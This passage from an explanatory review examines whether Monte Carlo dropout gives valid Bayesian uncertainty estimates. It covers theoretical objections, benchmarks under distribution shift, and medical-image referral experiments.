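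A real network has millions of weights, and nobody can compute the integral exactly. Variational inference replaces it with an optimisation. One picks a family of simple distributions q(ω) and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q and equals zero when the two distributions are the same. The posterior is unknown, but it turns out that one can minimise the divergence from it by minimising

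−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

This differs from the divergence only by log p(Y | X), which is the same for every q. The first term is small when q gives high probability to weights that fit the data. The second is small when q is close to the prior, which discourages overfitting.

The optimisation finds the best member of the family, but even that may be a poor approximation to the posterior. Much of the argument about MC dropout is about whether it is.

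### How dropout fits the scheme

Gal and Ghahramani start from a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several Gaussian processes in layers. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that puts a distribution directly over functions. They approximate each layer with a finite sum with one term per hidden unit, which turns the deep Gaussian process into a neural network with random weights. They then use variational inference over those weights.

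For the approximating distribution q, they take the weight matrix of each layer and multiply it by random zeros:

Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ), where each entry of zᵢ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

Each column of the matrix Mᵢ holds the weights that carry one unit's signal to the next layer, and multiplying a column by zero deletes it. Drawing a sample from q therefore switches off random units, exactly as a dropout pass does. The user sets p, the probability of keeping a unit, so training optimises only the matrices Mᵢ.

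Putting this q into the variational objective gives ordinary dropout training:

1. The data term is a sum over the N training examples of the average loss over all possible patterns of switched-off units. There are too many patterns to average, so one draws a single random pattern for each example, which gives an unbiased estimate. Dropout training already does this.
2. With a Gaussian prior of length-scale l, the divergence from the prior is approximately Σᵢ (p l²/2) ‖Mᵢ‖², plus a similar term for the constants (biases) added in each layer. ‖Mᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, so this is a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay.
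3. Dividing everything by τN, where 1/τ is the assumed measurement noise, gives

(1/N) Σₙ E(yₙ, ŷₙ) + Σᵢ (p l² / (2τN)) ‖Mᵢ‖² + the bias terms

Here E is the usual training loss, which is squared error for predicting quantities and softmax loss for predicting classes. The expression is the standard loss for a network with dropout and weight decay of strength λ = p l²/(2τN), a rearrangement of the earlier formula for τ.

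On this reading, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has done variational inference without knowing it. Gal and Ghahramani stress that they don't simplify how people use dropout. But this claim is about how well their theory matches practice, and it doesn't establish how far q is from the true posterior.

### A spread that need not shrink

In a 2016 paper, Ian Osband raised the early objection that a posterior should narrow as data accumulate, but the dropout distribution need not. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) restates the objection and corrects an error in the earlier derivation that did not affect its message.

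A single linear layer is enough to see why. Let the trained weights be 1 and 2, let the input be (1, 1), and let the dropout rate be 0.5. The usual rescaling doubles whatever remains switched on, to keep the average output the same. The output is then 0, 2, 4 or 6, depending on which of the two inputs survive, and each value has a probability of one quarter. The mean is 3 and the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. For any weights w, input x and dropout rate r, the variance is

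(r / (1 − r)) × Σᵢ (wᵢ xᵢ)²

The formula has no term for the amount of data, so training on ten examples gives the same variance, 5, as training on ten million if both end at the same weights.

By comparison, a Bayesian linear model has an epistemic variance of 4/(n + 2) at the input (1, 1) if each weight has a prior variance of 1, the measurement noise has a variance of 1, and the n training examples are split equally between the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). This variance is 0.33 after ten examples and 0.004 after a thousand.

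Data can still affect the dropout variance through the trained weights. Squared error under dropout includes the variance of the output, so training pushes the weights toward values that keep this variance low. Spreading the output across many units is one way to lower it. An output of 3 made from 100 weights of 0.03 has a variance of 0.09 instead of 5. But this reduction comes from the width of the layer, so a wide layer trained on little data can have it too. In a network with d interchangeable units that estimates the mean of some quantity, Osband and colleagues find that the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √((1 − p)/(dp)). With ten units and p = 0.5, the standard deviation is always 32% of the estimate, regardless of how many measurements there were or how much they varied.

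Osband and colleagues also prove a general result for any architecture. Copying every training example a hundred times doesn't change the average loss, the best weights or the dropout distribution. A Bayesian model would treat the copies as a hundred times as much evidence. They admit that the case is somewhat contrived. It also assumes that the strength of the weight decay stays fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's formula makes λ proportional to 1/N for a given prior and noise level. Following the formula would change the weights a little, but it wouldn't fix the problem in the linear example. The variance there would rise slightly with more data, because weaker weight decay allows larger weights.

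In a more realistic test, a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units was trained on a simple regression task with varying amounts of data. The spread of its dropout predictions did not narrow as the data increased. The spread between networks trained on resampled versions of the data was much more reasonable.

This matters most for software that chooses its own actions. Osband and colleagues consider an agent that repeatedly picks between two options with slightly different success rates and uses dropout samples to decide. In every round, dropout may switch off all the units that favor the better option, and the chance of this never falls to zero. The agent therefore keeps making the wrong choice at a steady rate, whereas an agent with a sound posterior makes it less and less often.

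*Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) derives a similar link between dropout and variational inference, and likewise concludes that the uncertainty is effectively "fixed in advance" by the dropout probability unless the model also learns that probability. Gal, Hron and Kendall made the probability learnable in *Concrete Dropout*, but Osband and colleagues note that this gives no guarantee about the error relative to exact inference.

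In large image networks, the spread does shrink with more data, but perhaps too little. When Kendall and Gal gave their street-scene network four times as many training images, its epistemic variance fell by about 30%. In the Bayesian linear model above, four times the data would cut the variance by nearly 75% when n is large. The comparison is only rough because a deep network is not a linear model.

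### Points instead of a smooth distribution

Another group of objections concerns the shape of q. The weights leaving a unit either have their trained values or are all zero, so q puts all of its probability on a finite number of points. A Gaussian prior spreads its probability smoothly, so it gives any finite set of points a probability of zero. The KL divergence has no meaningful value when q puts probability where the prior puts none. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) points out that one of the two terms in the variational objective is therefore undefined. Ghahramani also co-wrote the original paper.

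The original derivation had a way round this. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a narrow Gaussian. To see what this does, take one weight with a standard Gaussian prior (mean 0, variance 1) and an approximating Gaussian with mean m and width s. The divergence is

½(m² + s² − 1) − log s

The KL divergence between a Gaussian with mean m and a standard normal prior grows without limit as the Gaussian narrows to a point. For m = 1, it is 2.3 at a width of 0.1, 6.9 at 0.001 and 13.8 at one millionth. But moving m from 1 to 2 adds exactly 1.5 at every width. Training depends only on such differences, so one can subtract the growing part and keep m²/2, which is the weight decay penalty.

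Hron and colleagues proved that the subtraction works in general, under fairly mild conditions. They also showed that rounding both distributions to a grid, a repair Gal had proposed in his doctoral thesis, leads to the same limit. They call the resulting objective the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients are the same as before, so dropout training doesn't need to change.

An ordinary variational objective gives a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, so researchers can use it to compare priors or noise levels. The quasi-KL objective does not bound that quantity, and comparisons based on it could favour the settings that the dropout family fits best. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why users generally have to choose such settings by trial and error on held-out data. They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation to the posterior.

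Their harshest finding concerns Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by random noise instead of switching them off. It was introduced with a prior whose total probability is infinite. With common networks, the posterior's total probability is then infinite too, so the method has no valid posterior to approximate. This problem does not apply to MC dropout with a Gaussian prior, so the finding does not prove that MC dropout is non-Bayesian.

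In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue that MC dropout, which they call a mainstream "free lunch" in medical imaging, is a poor approximation to Bayesian inference. They built a curve by adding ten bumps of random heights, so that the model had ten weights, and sampled noisy points from it. The exact posterior for this problem has a formula, so they could compare approximations against it. MC dropout can switch each weight on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves. None of them was the true curve, so the dropout posterior gave the true curve a probability of zero. Its divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, while the Gaussian approximations they tried had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

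Assigning zero probability to the exact true model is less serious than it sounds. Any method that averages a finite number of networks, including deep ensembles, will almost certainly do the same. Its predictions can still be close to the right ones if the networks have sensible weights.

The more serious complaint is that the spread of dropout's sampled weights doesn't reflect how precisely the data determine them. Training chooses one set of weights, and each sample is a copy of that set with some weights changed to zero. A Bayesian posterior would be wide for weights that the data leave undetermined and narrow for those that the data determine precisely. With dropout, a weight of 2 is sampled as either 0 or 2 (before rescaling) in both cases. Gal and Ghahramani noted that their approximating distribution is highly multimodal, meaning it has many separate peaks. Le Folgoc and colleagues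 argue that these peaks are an artefact, because they appear even when the true posterior has only one.

They suggest reading MC dropout as a different model, in which every weight has an on/off switch with a prior probability of being on. Bayesian inference would use the data to update those probabilities, but MC dropout fits only the weights and keeps drawing the switches from the prior. This is another way to see why the spread need not shrink.

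### No extra uncertainty between two known regions

The objections so far are about distributions over weights, which matter to clinics and car makers only through their effect on predictions. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied the predictions directly. They proved that for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, with dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input. Between any two of its points, a convex curve never rises above the straight line that joins them. So if the variance is low at two inputs, it must also be low everywhere on the line between them, even if there are no data there.

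The proof is short. Hidden unit i computes aᵢ(x), a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and passes on its positive part, max(0, aᵢ(x)). The output is

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(0, aᵢ(x)) + b

1. Dropout leaves the inputs alone, so nothing before the hidden layer is random. Only the output weights wᵢ vary between passes.
2. Dropout switches the units off independently, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances: Var f(x) = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b).
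3. Along any straight line, aᵢ(x) changes at a constant rate. The square of its positive part is zero on one side and an upward-curving parabola on the other, which is a convex shape.
4. Adding convex functions with positive coefficients gives a convex function.

One example is a network with one input x and two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Both output weights are 1 and the dropout rate is 0.5, with rescaling. Under dropout sampling, the variance of the output is x². If all the training data lie near −1 and 1, the variance is about 1 at the data and zero halfway between them, where there are no data. A different prior or a better optimiser could change the weights but couldn't make the variance peak at that midpoint.

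Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, so convexity isn't a fault in itself. Foong and colleagues therefore had to show that exact inference in this kind of network behaves differently. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of points and compared MC dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers treat as the gold standard, and with the Gaussian process that such a network turns into as it becomes infinitely wide. These two references gave almost identical results, with markedly higher uncertainty between the clusters than near them. MC dropout was as confident between the clusters as at the data.

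Dropping inputs as well doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the variance at the origin still cannot exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surround it.

Foong and colleagues expect the limitation to matter most for inputs with few dimensions, such as positions on a map, where new cases often fall between those in the training data. A small network that predicts a patient's risk from age and a few blood tests might be another example. If it were trained only on data from children and pensioners, it could be overconfident about a 40-year-old. The theorem applies less directly to images, because the point halfway between two scans is one scan overlaid on the other, which no scanner would produce, and because image networks have many more layers.

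Depth helps in principle. Foong and colleagues also proved that networks with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance arbitrarily closely at the same time, over a bounded range of inputs. So some choice of weights makes MC dropout's uncertainty low at the data and high in the gap. This again assumes that the inputs are not dropped. If they are, the variance cannot be small at two inputs with very different predictions, however deep the network is. The theorem does not establish how many units the approximation needs or whether training would find the right weights. In Foong and colleagues' experiments with deeper networks on small, low-dimensional datasets, training could still produce too little uncertainty between clusters.

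### A recent test with two hidden layers

*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, December 2025) reports a similar comparison. Each model had to learn a curve made of a sine wave and a random parabola from 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with no training inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, with a dropout rate of 0.15 on both layers. The other models were a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with weights sampled by a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

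All three methods fitted the curve better as the number of points grew. The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network were narrow near the data and widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. When the researchers raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout intervals widened but remained nearly uniform in width.

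A second task had two inputs and a pattern of ripples inside a circle that contained no training data. The dropout network, now with 124 units in each hidden layer, was trained on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500, which gave them a similar fit to the training data. The dropout network made large errors inside the circle, but its predicted variance was the same there as outside. The Gaussian process had higher predicted variance inside the circle.

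Both networks had two hidden layers, so Foong and colleagues' convexity theorem does not apply to them. Their second theorem shows that a wide enough network could have had a better-shaped variance, but training evidently didn't produce one.

Djupskås and colleagues found a partial fix. They trained the one-input network several times from different random seeds and pooled the predictions. The pooled uncertainty rose in the gap and beyond the data, much as it did for the Bayesian methods, because predictions from networks with different seeds differ most where data are scarce. Its shape was even closer to the Bayesian one when they trained the networks without dropout. The improvement therefore seems to come from using several networks, as a deep ensemble does, and it requires several times as much training.

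These results may not hold for medical scans and street scenes. The networks were tiny, the inputs had one or two dimensions, and the target in the one-dimensional case was a smooth curve of the kind that Gaussian processes fit well. The reported comparisons use a single dropout rate. The researchers call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method.

In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, however, the dropout spread did widen with distance from the data. The two results may be compatible. Far enough from the data, each thinned ReLU network becomes a straight line, and lines with different slopes diverge, but the networks can still agree close to the data or in a gap within it. More importantly for images, Kendall and Gal's street-scene network also gave far higher epistemic scores to pictures of indoor rooms than to street scenes.

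### Does the method need to be Bayesian?

Some of MC dropout's poor reputation comes from unfair comparisons. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal, 2018) examined a popular benchmark of small regression tasks, such as predicting the strength of concrete. Several newer methods had reportedly beaten MC dropout on it. But the dropout networks had been trained for 40 passes through the data, while the newer methods had been trained until they stopped improving.

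Mukhoti and colleagues trained the dropout networks for 4,000 passes through the training data and tuned the dropout rate and noise level. On a dataset on building energy efficiency, the root-mean-square error fell from 1.66 to 0.54. The average log-likelihood, which is higher when a method gives more probability to the true values, rose from −1.99 to −1.21. Across nine datasets, MC dropout had the best log-likelihood on three, and Mukhoti and colleagues rank it a close second overall to the strongest of the newer methods.

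Gal, who co-invented the method, was one of the authors, but the complaint about training time is fair. But it answers a different criticism from the ones above. The test cases in this benchmark come from the same data as the training cases, so a method with nearly constant uncertainty can score well if the constant is about right. The networks also had only one hidden layer, as in Foong and colleagues' convexity theorem. A method can therefore score well here and still be overconfident in gaps between the data.

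*Bayesian Dropout* (2015) offers a different foundation, interpreting dropout as optimal inference under a particular constraint. It finds that dropout can make a model more robust when the model's assumptions are wrong, and that it had some advantages over ordinary Bayesian linear regression on a real dataset. This favours dropout, since assumptions are always somewhat wrong in practice, but the evidence concerns small regression models and does not show that the spread between passes is the right size.

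A more radical reply is that a score can be useful whether or not it comes from a posterior. Foong and colleagues say it is conceivable that an unreasonable prior and a poor approximation could together give practically useful uncertainty estimates that bear little relation to exact Bayesian ones, but they set the possibility aside. Even an exact posterior would not account for every error that matters to a hospital. Le Folgoc and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters from error that arises because the model describes the world poorly, and the posterior covers only the parameters. Misclassifying a disease that has no class in the network is an error of the second kind.

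Some of these objections matter more in practice than others. If the spread were five times too large for every scan, a clinic would still refer the same patients, as long as it had set its threshold on the same scores. Osband's objection is largely about this kind of error once a network has finished training. The error would matter more for a car's planner, or for a clinic that retrained its model on more data and kept the old threshold. The failure that Foong and Djupskås describe is worse for a clinic, because a score that is no higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones ranks patients in the wrong order, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

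Without the Bayesian claim, a manufacturer also loses the reason to expect MC dropout to behave well on untested inputs. It could then defend the method only with measurements, which would have to include the kinds of unfamiliar input the product will encounter.

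## What happens to the estimate when inputs differ from the training data?

In most experiments, MC dropout's uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data, but not enough to match the drop in accuracy. On some extreme inputs, the uncertainty falls.

### Appearance, mix of cases and new classes

Blur or a new camera changes an image's appearance but not its correct label, so uncertainty should rise only as much as accuracy falls. If accuracy drops from 95% to 70%, average confidence should drop to about 70%.

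An uncertainty estimate should not simply grow with distance from the training data, because a model can do well on inputs far from any it has seen. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a model that separates two classes by a single measurement. If the training values all lie near the boundary between the classes, the model will also do well on values far from it. But if they all lie at the two extremes, the model has to guess where the boundary is and will make errors in the middle.

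The mix of cases can change even when each image resembles the training data. Suppose 20% of the patients in the training data are ill, and a well-calibrated network gives a certain scan a 50% chance of showing disease. In a screening programme where 5% of people are ill, the same scan should get a probability of about 17%, provided that the disease looks the same in both groups. The scan doesn't show how common the disease is, so the spread between dropout passes can't show it either. Someone has to correct the probabilities using the new rate. The mix can also shift towards cases that are hard for the network to classify. A good uncertainty estimate would already be high for those cases, and the referral rate would rise with their number.

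When an input belongs to a class the network was not trained on, every class it can predict is wrong. Its confidence should therefore be low whichever class it predicts, so that the case goes to a human or a fallback system.

Even exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee higher uncertainty on inputs that differ from the training data. Slavutsky and Blei point out that a new input does not alter the posterior over the weights, so its distance from the training data adds no uncertainty by itself. Uncertainty rises only if the plausible weights, or in MC dropout the networks sampled with different units dropped, give different answers for that input.

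### Networks that share their mistakes

The thinned networks all come from one training run, so they share the features and shortcuts learned in that run. Suppose many photographs of cancerous moles in a training set include a ruler, and the network learns to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. Dropout training encourages a network to spread a useful feature over many units, because any one of them may be off. If ten units respond to rulers and the dropout rate is 0.5, on average only one pass in 1,024 loses all ten. In nearly all the rest, the ruler still pushes the answer towards cancer, so the passes can agree on the wrong diagnosis for a harmless mole photographed with a ruler.

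Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, used dropout to make new versions of a trained image classifier and counted the images on which the predicted label changed. They compared these versions with networks trained from different random starting points. The dropout versions made predictions similar to the original's. At the same accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed more, and the gap was wider for harder problems and more powerful networks.

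*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared MC dropout with a deep ensemble, using classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. It measured how much each method's predictions disagreed, with a score that in its usual form equals the mutual information. MC dropout scored 0.022 on familiar photographs, 0.088 on heavily corrupted ones and 0.122 on house numbers, compared with 0.037, 0.176 and 0.277 for the ensemble. Disagreement among the dropout passes therefore rose on unfamiliar inputs, but it was only about half that among the ensemble's members.

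Training the members of an ensemble separately does not eliminate all shared mistakes. Each would still be trained on the same images containing rulers, so several might learn the same shortcut.

### Growing more confident far from the data

Shared shortcuts can keep uncertainty from rising, and scaling up an input can make it fall. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence almost always approaches 100% as the scaling factor grows, and each dropout pass is a run of a ReLU network.

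To see how this affects the spread, suppose a network predicts death or survival from one blood measurement. Two dropout passes give raw scores of 0.5x and 1.5x in favour of death, where x is the measurement's distance from its average.

1. At x = 2, the scores are 1 and 3. The softmax turns them into probabilities of 73% and 95%, so the passes disagree noticeably.
2. A typing error multiplies x by ten. The scores become 10 and 30, which are ten times as far apart as before.
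3. Both probabilities are now above 99.99%, so the disagreement has vanished.

This helps to reconcile two results that seem to conflict. In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, the spread widened far from the data, but the network was predicting a quantity, and no softmax limited it to between 0 and 1. A classifier's passes can still disagree far from the data if they favour different classes. If two passes gave scores of −0.5x and 1.5x, their probabilities after the typing error would be close to 0 and 1.

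In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) found this kind of growing confidence in models trained on intensive-care records. The models used data from the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The records came from two American collections, with 21,139 and 38,072 stays. Each patient had 588 summary features, such as the maximum heart rate over part of the period. MC dropout predicted deaths about as well as an ordinary network or a deep ensemble, with an AUROC of about 0.85.

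Ulmer and colleagues imitated corrupted records by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient. They then checked whether the uncertainty score could separate the corrupted records from the originals, and repeated this with 100 different features. For most methods, including MC dropout, the AUROC fell as the multiplier grew and ended up much worse than chance, so records with extreme values tended to get lower uncertainty scores than the originals. Ordinary deep ensembles failed in the same way, so training several networks separately doesn't solve this problem.

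Ulmer and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of a classifier's decision regions. These regions are unbounded, and confidence is high throughout most of each one, even where there were no training data. Averaging several slightly different classifiers widens the uncertain strip along the boundaries, but confidence stays high in most of the areas without training data.

The practical danger depends on the kind of data. A camera cannot deliver an image scaled up 10,000 times, and hospital software could reject an impossible heart rate with a range check. But a new kind of patient is more likely to have an unusual combination of individually normal values, which a range check would not catch.

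Ulmer and colleagues also withheld one group of patients at a time from training, such as women, Black patients, people with epilepsy or emergency admissions, and checked whether uncertainty was higher for that group. Newborns were the only group in either collection that the methods could distinguish from the patients used in training. For some groups, failing to detect the difference was harmless as measured by AUROC. In the smaller collection, MC dropout predicted deaths among withheld Black patients with an AUROC of 0.85, the same as for patients in general, so there was little loss of accuracy to warn about.

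The results were worse for emergency patients in that collection. The AUROC for predicting their deaths was only 0.74, and the uncertainty scores barely distinguished them from patients like those in the training data. Some of the drop in AUROC may have come from the much smaller training set, since emergency patients made up 87% of the stays and were withheld from training. Even so, a clinic using the model would have received poorer predictions without a warning.

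### The 2019 benchmark

Corrupted photographs allow a more controlled test, because researchers can increase the corruption step by step while the right answers stay the same. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each to the test sets of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

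They ran MC dropout with 128 passes and compared it with several other methods, including ensembles of ten networks and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides an ordinary network's raw scores by a single number before the softmax. That number is chosen using held-out data similar to the training data, and prediction still takes one forward pass.

The table gives the calibration error (ECE) of four methods. The percentiles are calculated across all 80 corrupted versions. Calibration generally worsened as the corruption got stronger, so the last column mostly reflects strong corruption.

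| Dataset | Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
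| ImageNet | MC dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| ImageNet | Deep ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

MC dropout was much better calibrated than an ordinary network throughout, and at the 25th percentile it was the best calibrated of the four methods on both datasets. But its calibration error then grew faster than the ensemble's. On CIFAR-10, dropout's error was about eight times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th, while the ensemble's was three and a half times as large. At the 75th percentile on CIFAR-10, dropout was also only slightly better calibrated than temperature scaling, which needs one pass instead of 128. Good calibration on familiar or mildly corrupted images was therefore a poor predictor of calibration on badly corrupted ones.

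A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, penalises this as well as poor calibration. On ImageNet, MC dropout was better calibrated than the ordinary network, but its median Brier score was slightly worse (0.754 compared with 0.733) because its predictions were less accurate or less informative. On CIFAR-10, dropout was better on this measure too, at 0.349 compared with 0.425. Ovadia and colleagues tuned the settings for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet, which may account for some of the difference.

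Ensembles did best in most of Ovadia and colleagues' tests. In one test, the models predicted clicks on advertisements from numbers and categories, and the researchers replaced categories at random to make the inputs differ from the training data. Here the ensemble did not always do best, and MC dropout had a better Brier score when more than 60% of the categories were replaced.

In one experiment, networks learned to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences and were then tested on a mixture of those ten and 60 new classes. MC dropout did better than temperature scaling, and ensembles did best. But even for the ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

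### Newer comparisons

Zamyatin and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 part of this benchmark with a different network and five training runs per method. Accuracy was about 94% on familiar photographs and fell to 56–58% at the strongest level of corruption.

| Method | ECE, familiar photographs | ECE, strongest corruption | AUROC, house numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 0.893 |
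| MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.924 |

Dropout again reduced the calibration error, but a large error remained. An ECE of 0.251 at 58% accuracy is consistent with the model's average confidence still being about 83%. Dropout was no better than a single network at telling house numbers from photographs like those in the training data.

Many current systems start from a network pretrained on a very large dataset and then train it briefly on the task at hand. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty methods on pretrained transformers. After training on CIFAR-100, the networks had to recognise photographs from CIFAR-10 as coming from outside the training data. The AUROC was 0.750 for MC dropout, 0.766 for a single network and 0.792 for an ensemble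 of four.

Dropout also reduced accuracy, from 82% to 79% on CIFAR-100 and from 86% to 77% on photographs of flowers. A plausible reason is that switching off units disrupts features the network learned during pretraining, and brief further training does not restore them. However, a language model with seven billion weights answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately with dropout as without it.

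There are two reasons to be cautious about this comparison. Turkoglu and colleagues were promoting their own method, and Mukhoti and colleagues showed that such comparisons have treated dropout unfairly before. Turkoglu's team also used the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction to recognise foreign images, so the experiment did not test whether disagreement between passes would have done better.

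*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) found that the variance of MC dropout's predictions tracked their error better than that of a five-network ensemble under mild and moderate shift, but worse under strong shift. The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.42 for dropout and 0.04 for the ensemble under mild shift, 0.21 and 0.04 under moderate shift, and 0.45 and 0.83 under strong shift. The ensemble probably did poorly under the smaller shifts because its networks had converged on nearly the same solution, which made their disagreement a poor indicator of their errors. Dropout cannot collapse in this way because it adds its own noise.

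### Recognising new data and ranking errors

*Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (Khanal and Zhou, 2026) describes a transformer trained to recognise 120 human actions from the three-dimensional positions of 25 joints. It was right 63% of the time on people it had not seen before. Khanal and Zhou then tested it on 29,005 clips of gym exercises. Software had estimated the positions of 17 joints from ordinary video, without depth, so they set the depth values to zero. Accuracy fell to 1.6%, compared with the 0.8% expected from random guessing among 120 actions.

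Softmax confidence separated the gym clips from familiar data with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for MC dropout (predictive entropy over 20 passes) and 0.98 for disagreement within an ensemble of three networks. Khanal and Zhou also tried 5, 10 and 30 dropout passes, but neither accuracy nor the ranking of errors improved, as expected, since extra passes only measure the same spread more precisely. The network's internal features for the gym clips fell among those for familiar actions, so switching off units gave little indication that the clips were unfamiliar.

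Even the high AUROCs did not make the system safe, because a score can separate new data from familiar data without separating wrong predictions from correct ones. A score of 0 for every familiar clip and 1 for every gym clip would separate the two groups perfectly, but it would not show which gym predictions to trust. When Khanal and Zhou kept the half of the gym clips on which MC dropout was most confident, 99.4% of the predictions were wrong.

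That figure is weaker evidence against dropout than it seems. At 1.6% accuracy, the model gets only 16 of 1,000 gym clips right. Even if a perfect ranking by confidence put all 16 among the 500 clips that the system kept, 97% of those 500 would still be wrong. Ranking becomes useful only when the model gets a fair number of cases right. After Khanal and Zhou retrained the network on labelled gym clips, its accuracy in one run was 37%. In the more confident half, 57% of the predictions were wrong, compared with the 63% expected in a random half.

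The right response therefore depends on how far accuracy has fallen. If the model is nearly always wrong on the new data, the system should reject all of it, which requires a score that distinguishes new data from familiar data. If accuracy has fallen from 95% to 70%, rejecting everything would discard many right answers, so it matters more how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones within the new data.

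## How well does it pick out wrong diagnoses in medical images?

When new images resemble the training data, MC dropout is fairly good at picking out wrong diagnoses. On images from other hospitals, it ranges from just as good to hardly better than choosing cases at random.

### Retinal photographs

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) ran an early large test on diabetic retinopathy in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They used about 28,000 retinal photographs to train one network to detect any retinopathy and another to detect anything more than mild disease. They tested both on 53,576 photographs from the same collection and 1,200 from a separate one. The networks had a dropout rate of 0.2 after each main layer. Each network processed each photograph 100 times, which took less than 200 milliseconds in total. The uncertainty score was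 the standard deviation of the predicted probability of disease across those passes.

The table gives the AUROC of the diagnoses for the photographs that remained after referral. This is the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher predicted probability of disease than a healthy one.

| Test photographs | Disease to detect | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
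| Same collection | Any | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Same collection | More than mild | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Separate collection | Any | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Separate collection | More than mild | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Referral helped at every step, and it helped about as much on the separate collection, but it missed most of the errors. For detecting any retinopathy in the same collection, referring 20% of the photographs raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to about 90%. The referred photographs therefore contained roughly 38% of the wrong diagnoses, nearly twice what random referral would have found.

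Leibig and colleagues also ran the same networks once with dropout off and referred the photographs with the least decisive softmax output to a specialist. This helped less than referring by dropout uncertainty. For detecting any retinopathy, it was worse than random referral until about 30% of the photographs had been referred. On an existing network that had dropout only in its last few layers, however, softmax confidence was a usable substitute.

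Most of dropout's advantage may have come from averaging the passes rather than from measuring how much they disagreed. When Leibig and colleagues ranked photographs by predictive entropy instead of the standard deviation, referral worked about as well. With two classes, predictive entropy depends only on how close the average probability is to 50%. Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, also found that averaging 50 dropout passes gave more accurate severity scores for an eye disease of premature babies and for knee osteoarthritis.

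The uncertainty score picked out patients whom a doctor would want to see. Some people in the collection had one healthy eye and one diseased eye, so it was unclear whether to classify them as healthy or diseased. Although the network processed each eye separately, nearly 20% of the photographs with a standard deviation above 0.2 came from these people, compared with about 8% of the other photographs.

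It was worse at recognising images that were not of eyes. Leibig and colleagues gave the networks 49,101 photographs of everyday objects, and the uncertainty scores overlapped considerably with those for retinas in the main test set. They also trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal features. It reconstructed the objects' features badly, which clearly separated the objects from the retinas. The separate collection of retinas had the lowest average uncertainty, even though it was new to the networks. The low uncertainty did no harm, because the networks also diagnosed that collection more accurately.

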